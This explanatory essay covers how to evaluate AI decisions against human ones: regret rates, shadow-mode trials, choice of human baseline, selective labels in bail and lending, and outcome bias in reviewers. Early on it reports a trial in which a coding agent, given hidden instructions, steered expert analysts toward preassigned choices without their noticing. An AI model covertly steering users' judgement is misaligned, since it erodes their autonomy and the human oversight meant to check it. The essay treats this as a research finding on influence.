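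People follow AI suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was incorrect, whatever their level of experience. The same document discusses a tool that police in Durham, England, used to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. An evaluator who later used the officers' decisions as a record of human judgement would partly be comparing the tool with itself.

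The clearest demonstration is a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts trained in causal inference to recommend a policy while working with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The trial tested the usual assumption that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 2026).

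The analysts had data from a fictional farming cooperative that ran a voluntary advisory service. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it, and needed to see productivity rise by about 3–4%. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four analytical choices they faced on the way:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
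- whether to compare changes over time between farms that joined and farms that didn't, or compare their levels with statistical adjustments
- whether to estimate the effect for the enrolled farms or for the full membership
- whether to weight farms equally or by production

Both options were defensible each time, and the final recommendation was a fifth decision. Xinzhiyuan's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the trial, notes that each choice could shift the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

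For each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly went against it. The analysts' four analytical choices matched the coin flips 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if the agent had no influence.

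The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). This offers limited reassurance, because in an exploratory analysis Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service from the four earlier coin flips alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation.

The agent often supplied the analyst's opinion rather than changing it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

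Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent its preferences.

The trial has limits. It used one task with synthetic data, the analysts were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Ordinary agents also aren't instructed to take sides, although they may still have preferences. KIberblick notes that an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. Because both options were defensible, following the agent wasn't a mistake, so the trial measured influence rather than error.

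The agent may even have made the work better. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. But the group without AI had only 11 people, who had chosen to work that way, so they may have differed from the AI users in other ways.

A regret rate that used these analysts' decisions as the human side of the comparison would be misleading. The evaluator would find that the agent and the analysts agreed 86% of the time, but would have found about the same agreement on the opposite choices if every coin had landed the other way.

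Expertise may protect people from some of this. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals took a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often left parts of the test unfinished to check the agent's work. But in Anthropic's trial, neither experience nor self-rated skill reliably reduced the agent's influence. This may be because expertise helps people catch invalid analyses, and there is no error to catch when the agent makes a defensible choice.

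Asking people afterwards whether the AI influenced them won't fix a contaminated record. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the agents mostly didn't. It is safer to hide the AI's output, as shadow mode does, or at least to make officers record a decision before they can see it.

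An officer may still have asked a chatbot about the claim. Banning chatbots during the study would give a purer human decision, but one the office no longer makes in practice. If officers normally use such tools, the evaluator could allow them, record which ones each officer used, and describe the baseline as officers working with their usual tools. The evaluator can't, however, let officers use the system under test.

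### What people know and what the law requires

One good reason to take the human's decision seriously is that people often have information that never reaches the file. An officer may have heard a claimant explain the payslip over the phone, and a doctor can see that a patient looks ill. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that an algorithm used in pretrial release decisions did worse on its own than the judge.

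A regret rate counts every case in which the AI's action would have led to a worse result than the officer's, whether the cause was bad reasoning or missing information, such as something the officer learned in a phone call. The greater danger is that the reviewers lack that information too. A panel that sees only the file may conclude that the officer ignored the evidence, when the officer had more evidence than the panel. Officers should therefore record such information when they decide, in a note that the reviewers can read and the AI can't.

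The human's decision is also evidence of the correct answer. When the human is right 85% of the time and an AI with independent errors is right 70% of the time, the human is right in 71% of their disagreements. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the human is right in only 39% of them. An agency that doesn't know how accurate its AI is therefore has good reason to let the officer's decision stand, but that doesn't justify recording the AI as wrong.

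Accountability is another argument for human decisions. An officer can give reasons, and an agency can discipline or retrain an officer who keeps making the same mistake. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* reports a warning that heavy reliance on AI agents could leave a "responsibility gap", with no person clearly answerable for harm. EDPS adds that human involvement should not become a way to deflect accountability, and that some operators lack real authority to overrule the system. These arguments concern who should decide, so they don't show which of two decisions on a particular claim was better.

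The law often makes the human's decision the default. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally protects people from solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. When the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton argued that rules on human oversight are flawed to the extent that they imply the machine must be wrong whenever it disagrees with a person.

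That criticism is fair for evaluation, but a legal default doesn't depend on that assumption. It determines whose decision takes effect, and the law allows appeals because that decision may be wrong. The officer's refusal of the housing claim stands until someone overturns it, even if the payroll records would have shown on the first day that the man was entitled to the money. The officer's decision can therefore be the baseline in a regret rate, against which the AI's decision is judged better or worse, without also being the reference standard.

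When the human and the AI disagree, neither has to prevail. Debevoise & Plimpton imagine a dermatologist and a machine that are each 90% accurate at identifying cancerous moles but make different mistakes. A clinic could order a biopsy if either suspected cancer. This would increase the total number of errors, because more people with harmless moles would have a biopsy, but it would catch cancers that the dermatologist missed. That is probably a good trade for moles, but less clearly so for mammograms, because a breast biopsy is more invasive and costly.

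### Which human to compare with

An AI can look better or worse depending on which humans an evaluator compares it with. In *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations. They argue that such baselines are often neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims that a model is "super-human". Their checklist includes who the people were, how the researchers recruited them and under what conditions they worked.

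Coverage of MAI-DxO shows why those details matter. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that the system is more than twice as accurate as general physicians, while Park's headline figure is 3.7 times. Both describe the same 83% accuracy, but Revell's multiple fits the physicians who could look things up, and Park's uses those who couldn't. Park also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were generalists and internists, while in a real hospital, specialists or a team would handle cases this hard. The study is good evidence that the AI beats a generalist working alone on these cases, but it doesn't show how the AI compares with those specialists or teams.

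The same choice arises at the benefits office. The figures below are for an AI that is right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of everyone else's. The best officer's accuracy and the success of appeals are invented.

| Baseline | Baseline's accuracy | Regret rate | Improvement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer who handled the claim | 85% | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| The office's best officer | 95% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
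| Majority vote of three officers | 93.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| The officer's decision after any appeal | 90% | 9% | 9% |

The regret rate barely changes, because it can't exceed the AI's 10% error rate in any row. The improvement rate falls from 13.5% to 4.5%, which weakens the case for using the AI.

The regret rate uses the actual human decision as its baseline, which is the natural choice for an agency considering whether to replace what it does now. But that decision depends partly on luck. Another officer might have approved a claim that the first one refused, so a single regret may be weak evidence about the AI. Over many claims the luck mostly averages out, provided that claims reach officers more or less at random.

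A typical practitioner is a better baseline for judging a single case, or for a conclusion that should still hold after the current staff leave. To measure what a typical practitioner would decide, several officers must decide the same claim independently. This costs more, but it also provides a noise audit, which shows how much the officers disagree. The evaluator can then report how often the AI did worse than the most common answer, or than an officer drawn at random.

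Comparing the AI with the best practitioner makes sense for an agency that could realistically send more claims to its best people. But picking that person from past results is risky. If 20 officers each had an 85% chance of deciding any claim correctly and each decided 100 claims, the top scorer would probably reach about 91% by chance alone. An evaluator should choose the best officer on one set of claims and measure that officer's accuracy on another.

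A panel is usually more accurate than one officer, though the 93.9% in the table assumes that the three officers make independent errors. Officers with the same training and the same badly written guidance will make many of the same errors. A panel is also a demanding baseline if the agency has never used one. If an AI would replace one officer, doing worse than three is a reason to reject it only if the agency is willing to pay for three. A panel used as the baseline can't also be the reference standard, because its decisions would then be correct by definition.

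It would be unfair to compare human decisions after appeal with AI decisions before appeal, because claimants could presumably appeal against the AI too. In the table, appeals correct a third of the officers' wrong decisions, which makes their process as accurate as the AI. If appeals also corrected a third of the AI's errors, its accuracy would rise to 93.3%, its regret rate against the officers' process would be 6%, and its improvement rate would be 9.3%.

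Appeals correct wrongful refusals more often than overpayments, because people who are wrongly paid rarely have a reason to appeal. If an AI made fewer wrongful refusals and more overpayments than the officers, appeals would therefore correct a smaller share of its errors. Even a claimant who wins an appeal after six months has gone those months without money for rent, and the value assigned to the original decision should reflect that.

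## The outcome of the action that was not taken

To judge whether the AI or the officer did better on a claim, an evaluator needs the results of two actions, but the agency takes only one. Statisticians who study cause and effect write $Y_i(a)$ for the outcome that case i would have under action a. They call these potential outcomes, because each case has one for every available action, whichever action someone takes. In the housing example, $Y(\text{refuse})$ is what happened to the man after the officer refused his claim, and $Y(\text{pay})$ is what would have happened if the agency had paid it.

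The regret rate compares the value of $Y_i(a_i)$, the outcome under the AI's action, with that of $Y_i(h_i)$, the outcome under the human's action. When the two actions differ in shadow mode, the evaluator can observe $Y_i(h_i)$ but not $Y_i(a_i)$.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, use potential outcomes to define a human mistake. They code a yes-or-no decision as 1 or 0, write D for what a person decides without help, and measure Y so that higher values are better:

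$$M = Y(1-D) - Y(D)$$

The mistake M is the gain from reversing the human's decision, and it is negative if the decision was right. With only two options, an AI that disagrees with the human always proposes the other option, so M is also the value of the AI's action minus the value of the human's. A disagreement is an improvement if M is above the tolerance, and a regret if M is negative by more than the tolerance.

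McLaughlin and Spiess could calculate M exactly in an online experiment because they had invented the job applicants and fixed in advance which ones were good. Each subject decided whether to hire each of 25 applicants. The subject knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. Unaided subjects made the right decision 69.5% of the time, and an algorithm deciding alone could reach 76%.

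The published results also show how often unaided subjects wrongly hired or wrongly rejected each personality type, which is enough to work out a regret rate. The algorithm would have done better than the subject in about 23% of decisions and worse in about 17%. Real companies can't do this calculation because they never see how the applicants they reject would have done the job.

### Selective labels

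Bail is one of the best-studied examples of the problem. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home before trial. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that over 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk assessment tools to inform such decisions. The court later learns whether the police rearrested someone the judge released, but nobody learns whether a person kept in jail would have offended if released.

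Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. In machine learning, a label is the recorded answer for a case. The labels here are selective because the decision determines which of them can be observed later.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. When the software would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the company could use the repayment record to see which of them was right. Only approved loans had repayment records, so the company could not check whether the software would have been right to approve loans that officers had refused. Those extra approvals mattered most to the people who had been turned down.

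Filling in the missing outcomes from similar cases works only if the data contain every reason for the judge's decision that also affects the outcome, and an evaluator can rarely be sure of that. Suppose that 30% of released people with a certain criminal record are arrested again, and an analyst assumes the same rate for jailed people with that record. The judge may have jailed them because of something the record leaves out, such as a threat made in court, and 50% of them might have been arrested again if released. An AI that would have released them would then look safer than it is.

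### A randomised trial in a bail court

Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided that assumption by running a randomised trial, which they analyse in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing chooses between cash bail, which the arrestee must deposit to go free, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment uses the arrestee's age and nine facts about their criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation.

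A computer calculated the score for every case, but the judge saw it only in a randomly chosen half. Arrestees didn't know whether the judge had seen their score, so showing it to the judge could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision. Judges still decided every case, so this design can be used even where the law requires a human decision. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final result.

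They count cash bail as the correct decision for anyone who would be arrested for a new crime if released, and release as correct for everyone else. A decision-maker can therefore make two kinds of error: unnecessary bail, imposed on someone who would not have been arrested, and failed release, which ends in a new arrest.

The court can see every failed release but not which bail decisions were unnecessary. Because the trial randomised when the judge saw the score, both halves should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Suppose that, in every 1,000 cases, the judge releases 530 of those people with the score and 520 without it. Then the judge must have imposed unnecessary bail on 10 fewer people with the score, however many people in total would have stayed out of trouble. The trial can therefore measure how much the score changes the judge's error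 rate without revealing the error rate itself.

D'Amour shows that this comparison needs only two figures that a court can already count: the share of arrestees released and the share released and then rearrested. If both errors count equally, the change in the error rate is twice the change in the share released and rearrested, minus the change in the share released.

Seeing the score made little difference to how well judges decided. In *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Shin estimates that judges' error rate was 4.2 percentage points higher when they saw the score. The standard error is 3.6 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. Judges agreed with the score in about 75% of cases when they saw it, compared with 70% when they did not.

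The score never decided a case by itself, so the trial can give only a range for how it would have performed alone. According to Shin's figures, it would have imposed unnecessary bail in 6.7 to 12.7 more cases per hundred than the judge, and led to anywhere from 4.0 fewer to 2.0 more failed releases. It seems the score would have been harsher than the judge without clearly preventing more crime.

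Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts about each arrestee to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too would have imposed much more unnecessary bail than the judge, and its overall error rate was higher (*Supporting Information*). Llama 3 dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current models. The model also had less information than the judge. Imai (2025) explained in a talk about the trial that judges may also have a police affidavit and hear from a defence lawyer about the arrestee's job or family.

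### How far the trial can pin down a regret rate

An earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives the number of cases in which the judge and the score agreed or disagreed. The counts below are for the 943 cases that the judge decided without seeing the score, so they are equivalent to a shadow-mode study.

| Judge's decision | Score's advice | Cases | Is the outcome under release known? |
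|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 510 | Yes, but the two agree |
| Release | Cash bail | 195 | Yes |
| Cash bail | Release | 89 | No |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | No, but the two agree |

In the 195 cases where the judge released someone and the score advised cash bail, the court knows what happened after release. If the person stayed out of trouble, the score's advice was worse than the judge's decision, and the case is a regret. If the police arrested the person again, the advice was better, and the case is an improvement. Each of the 89 cases where the judge imposed bail and the score advised release could be either a regret or an improvement.

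Let k be the number of people among the 195 who stayed out of trouble. The regret rate is lowest if the score was right in all 89 unknown cases and highest if it was wrong in all of them:

$$\frac{k}{943} \;\le\; \text{regret rate} \;\le\; \frac{k+89}{943}$$

The range is 89/943 wide, or about 9.4 percentage points, whatever k is. Collecting more cases of the same kind wouldn't narrow it, because the number of missing outcomes would grow along with the sample.

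The published counts don't give k, but figures from Imai's talk allow a rough estimate. Of the 705 people whom judges released without seeing the score, 211 (about 30%) were arrested for a new crime. If the same rate applied to the 195, k would be about 137 and the regret rate would be between 14.5% and 24%. The true k may be lower, since the 195 had been scored as risky.

Each of the 89 unknown cases is either a regret or an improvement, so counting one as an improvement instead of a regret lowers the regret rate and raises the improvement rate by the same amount. The range of possible values for the gap between the two rates, which is also the gap between the score's error rate and the judge's, is therefore twice as wide as the range for either rate, or about 19 points. D'Amour derives the same width for a study with one group of cases.

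Using both halves of the trial narrows the range. Judges who saw the score more often followed its advice to release, so only 70 of the 948 cases in that half had this kind of missing outcome. Randomisation makes the two halves alike, so what the court learned about people in one half also applies to the other. Among people the score would release, Ben-Michael and colleagues use the half with more failed releases to set a minimum for how many would fail if released. They set a minimum for successes in the same way, and only the remainder is unknown.

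Shin's figures use both halves, and a regret rate can be calculated from them. The number of extra unnecessary bail decisions under the score is k minus the number of people among the 89 who would have stayed out of trouble. Adding 89 to that difference gives the number of regrets. In percentage points, this adds 9.4 to Shin's range of 6.7 to 12.7, so the regret rate is between about 16% and 22%. The same method gives an improvement rate of about 7% to 13%.

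Even if the missing outcomes favoured the score as much as the data allow, the score would have done worse than the judge more often than better. But once Ben-Michael and colleagues allow for sampling error, the data clearly favour the judge only if unnecessary bail counts at least 1.78 times as heavily as a failed release.

The judge was not a very strong baseline either. If unnecessary bail is weighted at least roughly twice as heavily as a failed release, never imposing cash bail would beat the judge. Someone who puts that much weight on unnecessary bail has reason to reject the score, but also to question how the court already decides.

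The bounds can also guide individual decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for a rule that keeps the judge's decision unless the score would do better even in the worst case. Their rule follows the score only for people with fairly high risk ratings and a warning of violence, and it lowers the worst-case error rate by just 0.4 points.

### When both outcomes matter

Under the trial's standard, whether a decision is correct depends only on what would happen after release. Cash bail therefore counts as correct for anyone who would commit a crime if released, even if bail wouldn't stop them. Some people pay the bail and go free. In Imai's counts, 53 of the 238 people given cash bail by a judge who hadn't seen the score were arrested for a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision might depend on what happens under both actions, and say that measuring this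 would generally require stronger assumptions.

Counting a decision as worse only when it leads to a worse result would also make the regret rate much less certain. The 195 cases that looked settled would no longer be settled, because the court knows what happened after release but not what would have happened under cash bail. The answer would then be unknown in all 284 disagreements, and the regret rate could be uncertain by as much as 30 points instead of 9.

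Randomising the actions can show which set of decisions does better on average, but not how often the AI's decision would have been worse than the human's. Suppose an agency takes 1,000 claims on which its officers and its AI disagree, and tosses a coin for each claim to decide which action takes effect. Six months later, half of the claimants in each group still have their homes, so the two sets of decisions did equally well on average. This could happen if no claimant's home depended on which decision took effect, or if half of the claimants would keep their homes only under the officer's decision and the other half only under the AI's.

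Each claimant was in only one group, so no amount of data of this kind can distinguish the two possibilities. Researchers call the share of people who would do well under one action and badly under the other the fraction negatively affected. Kallus, in *What's the Harm?* (2022), derives sharp bounds on it, meaning the narrowest range that the data can support, along with ways to estimate them. In the simplest case, let $p_h$ be the share of people who do well under the human's action and $p_a$ the share who do well under the AI's:

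$$\max(0,\; p_h - p_a) \;\le\; \text{fraction negatively affected} \;\le\; \min(p_h,\; 1 - p_a)$$

If 60% do well under the officers' decisions and 50% under the AI's, at least 10% must be worse off with the AI. Anyone harmed by the switch must do well under the officer's decision and badly under the AI's, so the upper limit is the smaller of those two shares. In the example where both shares are 50%, the limits are 0% and 50%.

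Knowing more about the claimants narrows the range. Suppose half of them are already behind on their rent, and that 20% of this group keep their homes under the officers' decisions and 30% under the AI's. In the other half, the figures are 80% and 70%. Both overall averages are still 50%. But between 0% and 20% of the first group are worse off with the AI, and between 10% and 30% of the second. Averaging the two groups gives a range of 5% to 25%. If the office's AI and officers disagree on a fifth of all claims, the regret rate is between 1% and 5%.

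The trial does determine the difference between the improvement rate and the regret rate, which equals the difference between the two average outcomes and is zero in this example. A randomised trial can therefore show whether switching to the AI would help on balance, but it leaves the number of people the switch would hurt largely unknown.

### Whether individual harm should guide policy

Some statisticians conclude that policy should be based on the average, not on counts of individuals harmed. In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), Sarvet and Stensrud contrast a counterfactual approach, which tries to count the people a treatment would harm, with an "interventionist" approach, which relies on what experiments can observe. They quote Dawid and Senn, who call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". Their own most serious objection is that when the outcome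 is death, a policy chosen by the counterfactual approach will generally lead to more deaths.

In Gelman and Mikhaeil's Russian roulette example, giving less weight to lives saved also leads the player to choose the deadlier gun. Anyone who gives harm extra weight has to accept that this can lead to the deadlier choice.

Mueller and Pearl, who favour the counterfactual approach, thought Sarvet and Stensrud wanted to remove counterfactual reasoning from the subject, and objected that a rational decision-maker can't ignore it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that the objection is misguided. They reanalyse Mueller and Pearl's examples and derive a general result that the two approaches always agree about harm, so people on both sides would make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

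If gains and losses count equally, agreement follows from the arithmetic above, because improvements minus regrets equals the difference in averages. An agency that cares only about the total can run a trial without estimating a regret rate. The rate matters if the agency would owe something to the people made worse off by the switch, such as compensation or an explanation, or if the losses would fall mainly on one group. In either case, the agency should publish the range that the data support, because a single figure would rest on assumptions that its trial can't check.

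### Ways to estimate the missing outcome

Randomising even a small share of disagreements provides some of the outcomes that are missing because of selective labels. The benefits office could pay a random tenth of the claims that its officers refused and its AI would have paid, and follow those claimants. This is easier to defend than refusing people whom an officer would have paid. The office would learn the average result of the AI's extra payments, though not how each of those claimants would have fared without the money.

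The estimate assumes that a payment has the same effect whoever decided on it. That could be false if officers usually phone the people they pay and give them advice. The estimate also assumes that one claim doesn't affect another, which would be false if all payments came from a fixed budget. Small differences take many cases to detect. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs with 2,000 cases would have an 82% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the judge's error rates with and without the score, but only a 30% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

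Where nobody will allow a lottery, evaluators can use the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) took this approach to bail. Suppose a lenient officer pays 900 of 1,000 claims and a strict one pays 800 of another 1,000. The office can find out how all 900 of the lenient officer's payments turned out. An evaluator lets the AI choose 100 of those 900 to refuse, which leaves 800, the same number the strict officer paid. If fewer of the remaining 800 are overpayments than of the strict officer's 800, the lenient officer and the AI together chose better than the strict officer.

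This comparison is fair only if claims reach the two officers roughly at random. It also can't test the AI on the 100 claims that the lenient officer refused. Some studies of this type also assume monotonicity, which means that a lenient decision-maker would release or pay everyone a strict one would. That is doubtful when people are as inconsistent as noise audits suggest. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that their design doesn't need this assumption.

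With driverless cars, the missing outcome is often the human's, because the software is driving and nobody sees what a person would have done. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has used as its comparison a computer model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard. Engineers put the model into a reconstruction of a dangerous moment, such as a car turning across its path, and calculate when it would brake or swerve and whether it would still crash. They can run the driving software through the same reconstruction to get both outcomes. A regret is then a crash that the modelled driver avoids and the software doesn't.

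Simulation suits driving because a near-collision lasts only a few seconds and the physics is well understood. The result still depends on how realistically the modelled driver and the other road users react. An always-attentive driver is also a harder baseline to beat than real drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at a phone. Simulating what a family would do in the six months after losing a benefit would be far more speculative.

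Evaluators can also use a proxy outcome, something they can measure in place of the missing result. Payroll records are a good proxy for whether a claim was valid, because they exist whether or not the agency pays. A proxy has to track what the evaluator cares about and must not be affected by the decision. New arrests can fail both requirements as a measure of crime, because the police may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, and jailing someone makes a new arrest unlikely.

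Even when an AI predicts a proxy accurately, acting on the prediction may not help. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study of a Wisconsin system that warns schools which pupils are likely to drop out. In that study, the system appeared to have little or no effect on student success. Liu and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat predictions as interventions and study what happens after people act on them. Some disagreements, such as which of two letters to a claimant is kinder, may have no observable outcome under either action.

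## Where facts settle the matter and where only judgement can

The ground-truth boundary separates disagreements that an observed fact can settle from those that only judgement can settle. A 6% regret rate based on payroll records deserves more trust than one based on reviewers' opinions, so an evaluator should work out how much of the rate comes from each kind of disagreement.

### Four classes of case

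A disagreement is easiest to settle when it depends on a fixed fact, one that is the same whatever anyone did. Suppose a dermatologist leaves a mole alone and an AI would have removed it. A biopsy the following week can show whether the mole was cancerous, and the decision to leave it had no effect on the result. The payroll records in the housing claim are another example. A fixed fact can still go unrecorded. If nobody takes a biopsy, the evaluator doesn't know whether the mole was cancerous.

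Other facts appear only after one of the two actions. A borrower's repayments, for example, exist only if the officer made the loan. Because of this problem, known as selective labels, an evaluator can settle some disagreements about loans but can only estimate who was right in the rest.

Sometimes no fact would settle the matter, but a rule or professional standard applies. Suppose a doctor prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat and an AI advises against them. Most sore throats clear up either way, so the patient's recovery is weak evidence about which decision was better. But a guideline may list the signs that justify a prescription, and a reviewer can check the patient's notes to see which decision followed it. That is a good reason to prefer that decision only if the guideline is good.

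Informed people may agree about the facts and the rules but disagree because their values differ. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, describe a 55-year-old man whose heart condition causes chest pain and has forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Some people would accept that risk in order to work and travel again, and others wouldn't. If a doctor chooses the operation and an AI would have advised against it, better survival statistics may not resolve the disagreement.

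### How to place a case

An evaluator can place a disagreement by taking these steps in order:

1. Write down the question whose answer would show which decision was better, before looking up the answer.
2. Ask whether the answer would be the same under either action. If so, the case turns on a fixed fact, and the next job is to find a record of it.
3. If the answer appears only under one action, check whether the human took that action. If so, the record can settle the case. If not, the case is undetermined unless the protocol allows an estimate.
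4. If no fact would settle it, look for a rule or professional standard that was in force on the day and gives one answer for this case.
5. If there is none, give several informed people the same material and ask for their reasons as well as their choices. If they disagree about how likely each result was, more evidence might help. If they agree about that but weigh the results differently, the disagreement is about values.

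When a case depends on several questions, the hardest one to settle determines its class. If the rules on back pay are unclear, the housing claim still needs judgement, whatever the payroll records show.

New evidence can change whether facts can settle a case. A late biopsy result turns a dispute about whether a doctor followed the referral guideline into one that a fact can settle. A patient's written wishes can resolve a disagreement about values if the protocol makes those wishes decisive. But if two pathologists read the same slide differently, the biopsy result is partly an opinion, and the evaluator should stop treating it as a settled fact.

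### A worse decision and a worse outcome

In the bypass example, the risk of death was 8% when the doctor chose the operation, whether the patient later lived or died. A death makes the outcome worse but not the decision. People who know the outcome find it hard to judge the decision separately, a tendency called outcome bias.

Baron and Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable). Most of the cases came in pairs that differed only in how they ended. A doctor's decision to go ahead with a bypass averaged 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all pairs, the students rated a decision 0.70 points higher after a success. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count.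 Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too.

Another of the experiments is especially relevant to regret rates because students learned what would have happened under the option not taken. They rated other people's choices between gambles, such as a certain $200 or an 80% chance of $300, on a scale from −30 to 30. They rated taking a gamble about 10 points higher when it paid off, and turning one down about 5 points higher when they learned it would have lost. Giving reviewers the counterfactual outcome can therefore add a second source of bias.

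*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The 44 participants who said outcomes shouldn't count also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96). Most participants thought outcomes should count, so many reviewers will probably judge by results on purpose unless the instructions tell them not to.

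Expertise doesn't remove the bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient was injured. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and split the versions at random between two sets of reviewers, who didn't know the purpose of the study. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. The worse injury led to significantly harsher ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs.

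In shadow mode, outcome bias affects only how reviewers judge the officer, because they may know how the officer's decision turned out, but nobody knows how the AI's would have. A bad outcome makes the officer look worse and lowers the measured regret rate, while a good outcome raises it. An evaluator who picks cases from a complaints file will see mostly bad outcomes, so the AI will tend to look better than it is.

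Hiding the outcome from reviewers can remove fair evidence about the decision. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be such evidence when the reviewer doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew. If an officer refuses a claimant who turns out to have hidden savings, the officer may have noticed something that never reached the file. That is a reason to look for what the officer noticed, but the officer shouldn't get credit for a lucky guess.

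### What was known then or what happened

Evaluators can defend either of two standards. They can judge both decisions on what was known at the time, or they can judge them on what happened and what would have happened. The formula for the regret rate stays the same, and only the value V of an action changes:

$$V_i^{\text{known}}(a) = E\left[v(Y_i(a)) \mid I_i\right] \qquad\qquad V_i^{\text{result}}(a) = v(Y_i(a))$$

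As before, $Y_i(a)$ is the outcome under action $a$, and $v$ is its value. $I_i$ is all the information about the case that was in the file or known to the officer on the day, including anything the officer heard over the phone. $E$ is the average over the outcomes possible given that information.

The two standards can give very different regret rates. Suppose doctors decline to operate on 100 men like the one with chest pain, and an AI would have operated on all of them. Assume that everyone who survives the operation is better off, and that the benefit is worth the risk under the protocol. The AI's decision was then better in all 100 cases given what was known, so there are no regrets by that standard. But about eight of the men would have died, so judging by results gives about eight regrets and 92 improvements.

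Nobody could have known in advance which eight patients would die, so those regrets aren't evidence of poor judgement. They also wouldn't average out in a larger sample, since 10,000 such patients would still produce a regret rate of about 8%. A hospital considering the AI still has good reason to want that figure, because it estimates how many patients the change would hurt. The standard based on results measures what happens to patients, including bad luck, while the standard based on what was known measures how well the AI and the doctors decide.

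When someone's job is at stake, it is fairer to judge their decision by what they knew when they made it. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019), for example, advises staff who review cases to consider the information known at the time before giving feedback. In the housing claim, refusing may have been reasonable given two confusing payslips, even if the payroll records later prove the man was entitled to the money. Judged by results, the AI's approval is still better, because he would have had his rent.

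A protocol for judging decisions on what was known at the time should also specify whether reviewers estimate the chances of outcomes or give an overall verdict, because the two methods can give different results. *Appropriateness of Care* describes a test of eight physicians on 45 situations in which a surgeon might perform an endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery. The physicians judged how appropriate surgery was overall in each situation. They also estimated the chances of outcomes such as a stroke within a year, with and without surgery, and the researchers used those estimates to calculate how appropriate it was. The two rankings had a significant positive correlation for only two physicians, and the correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.45.

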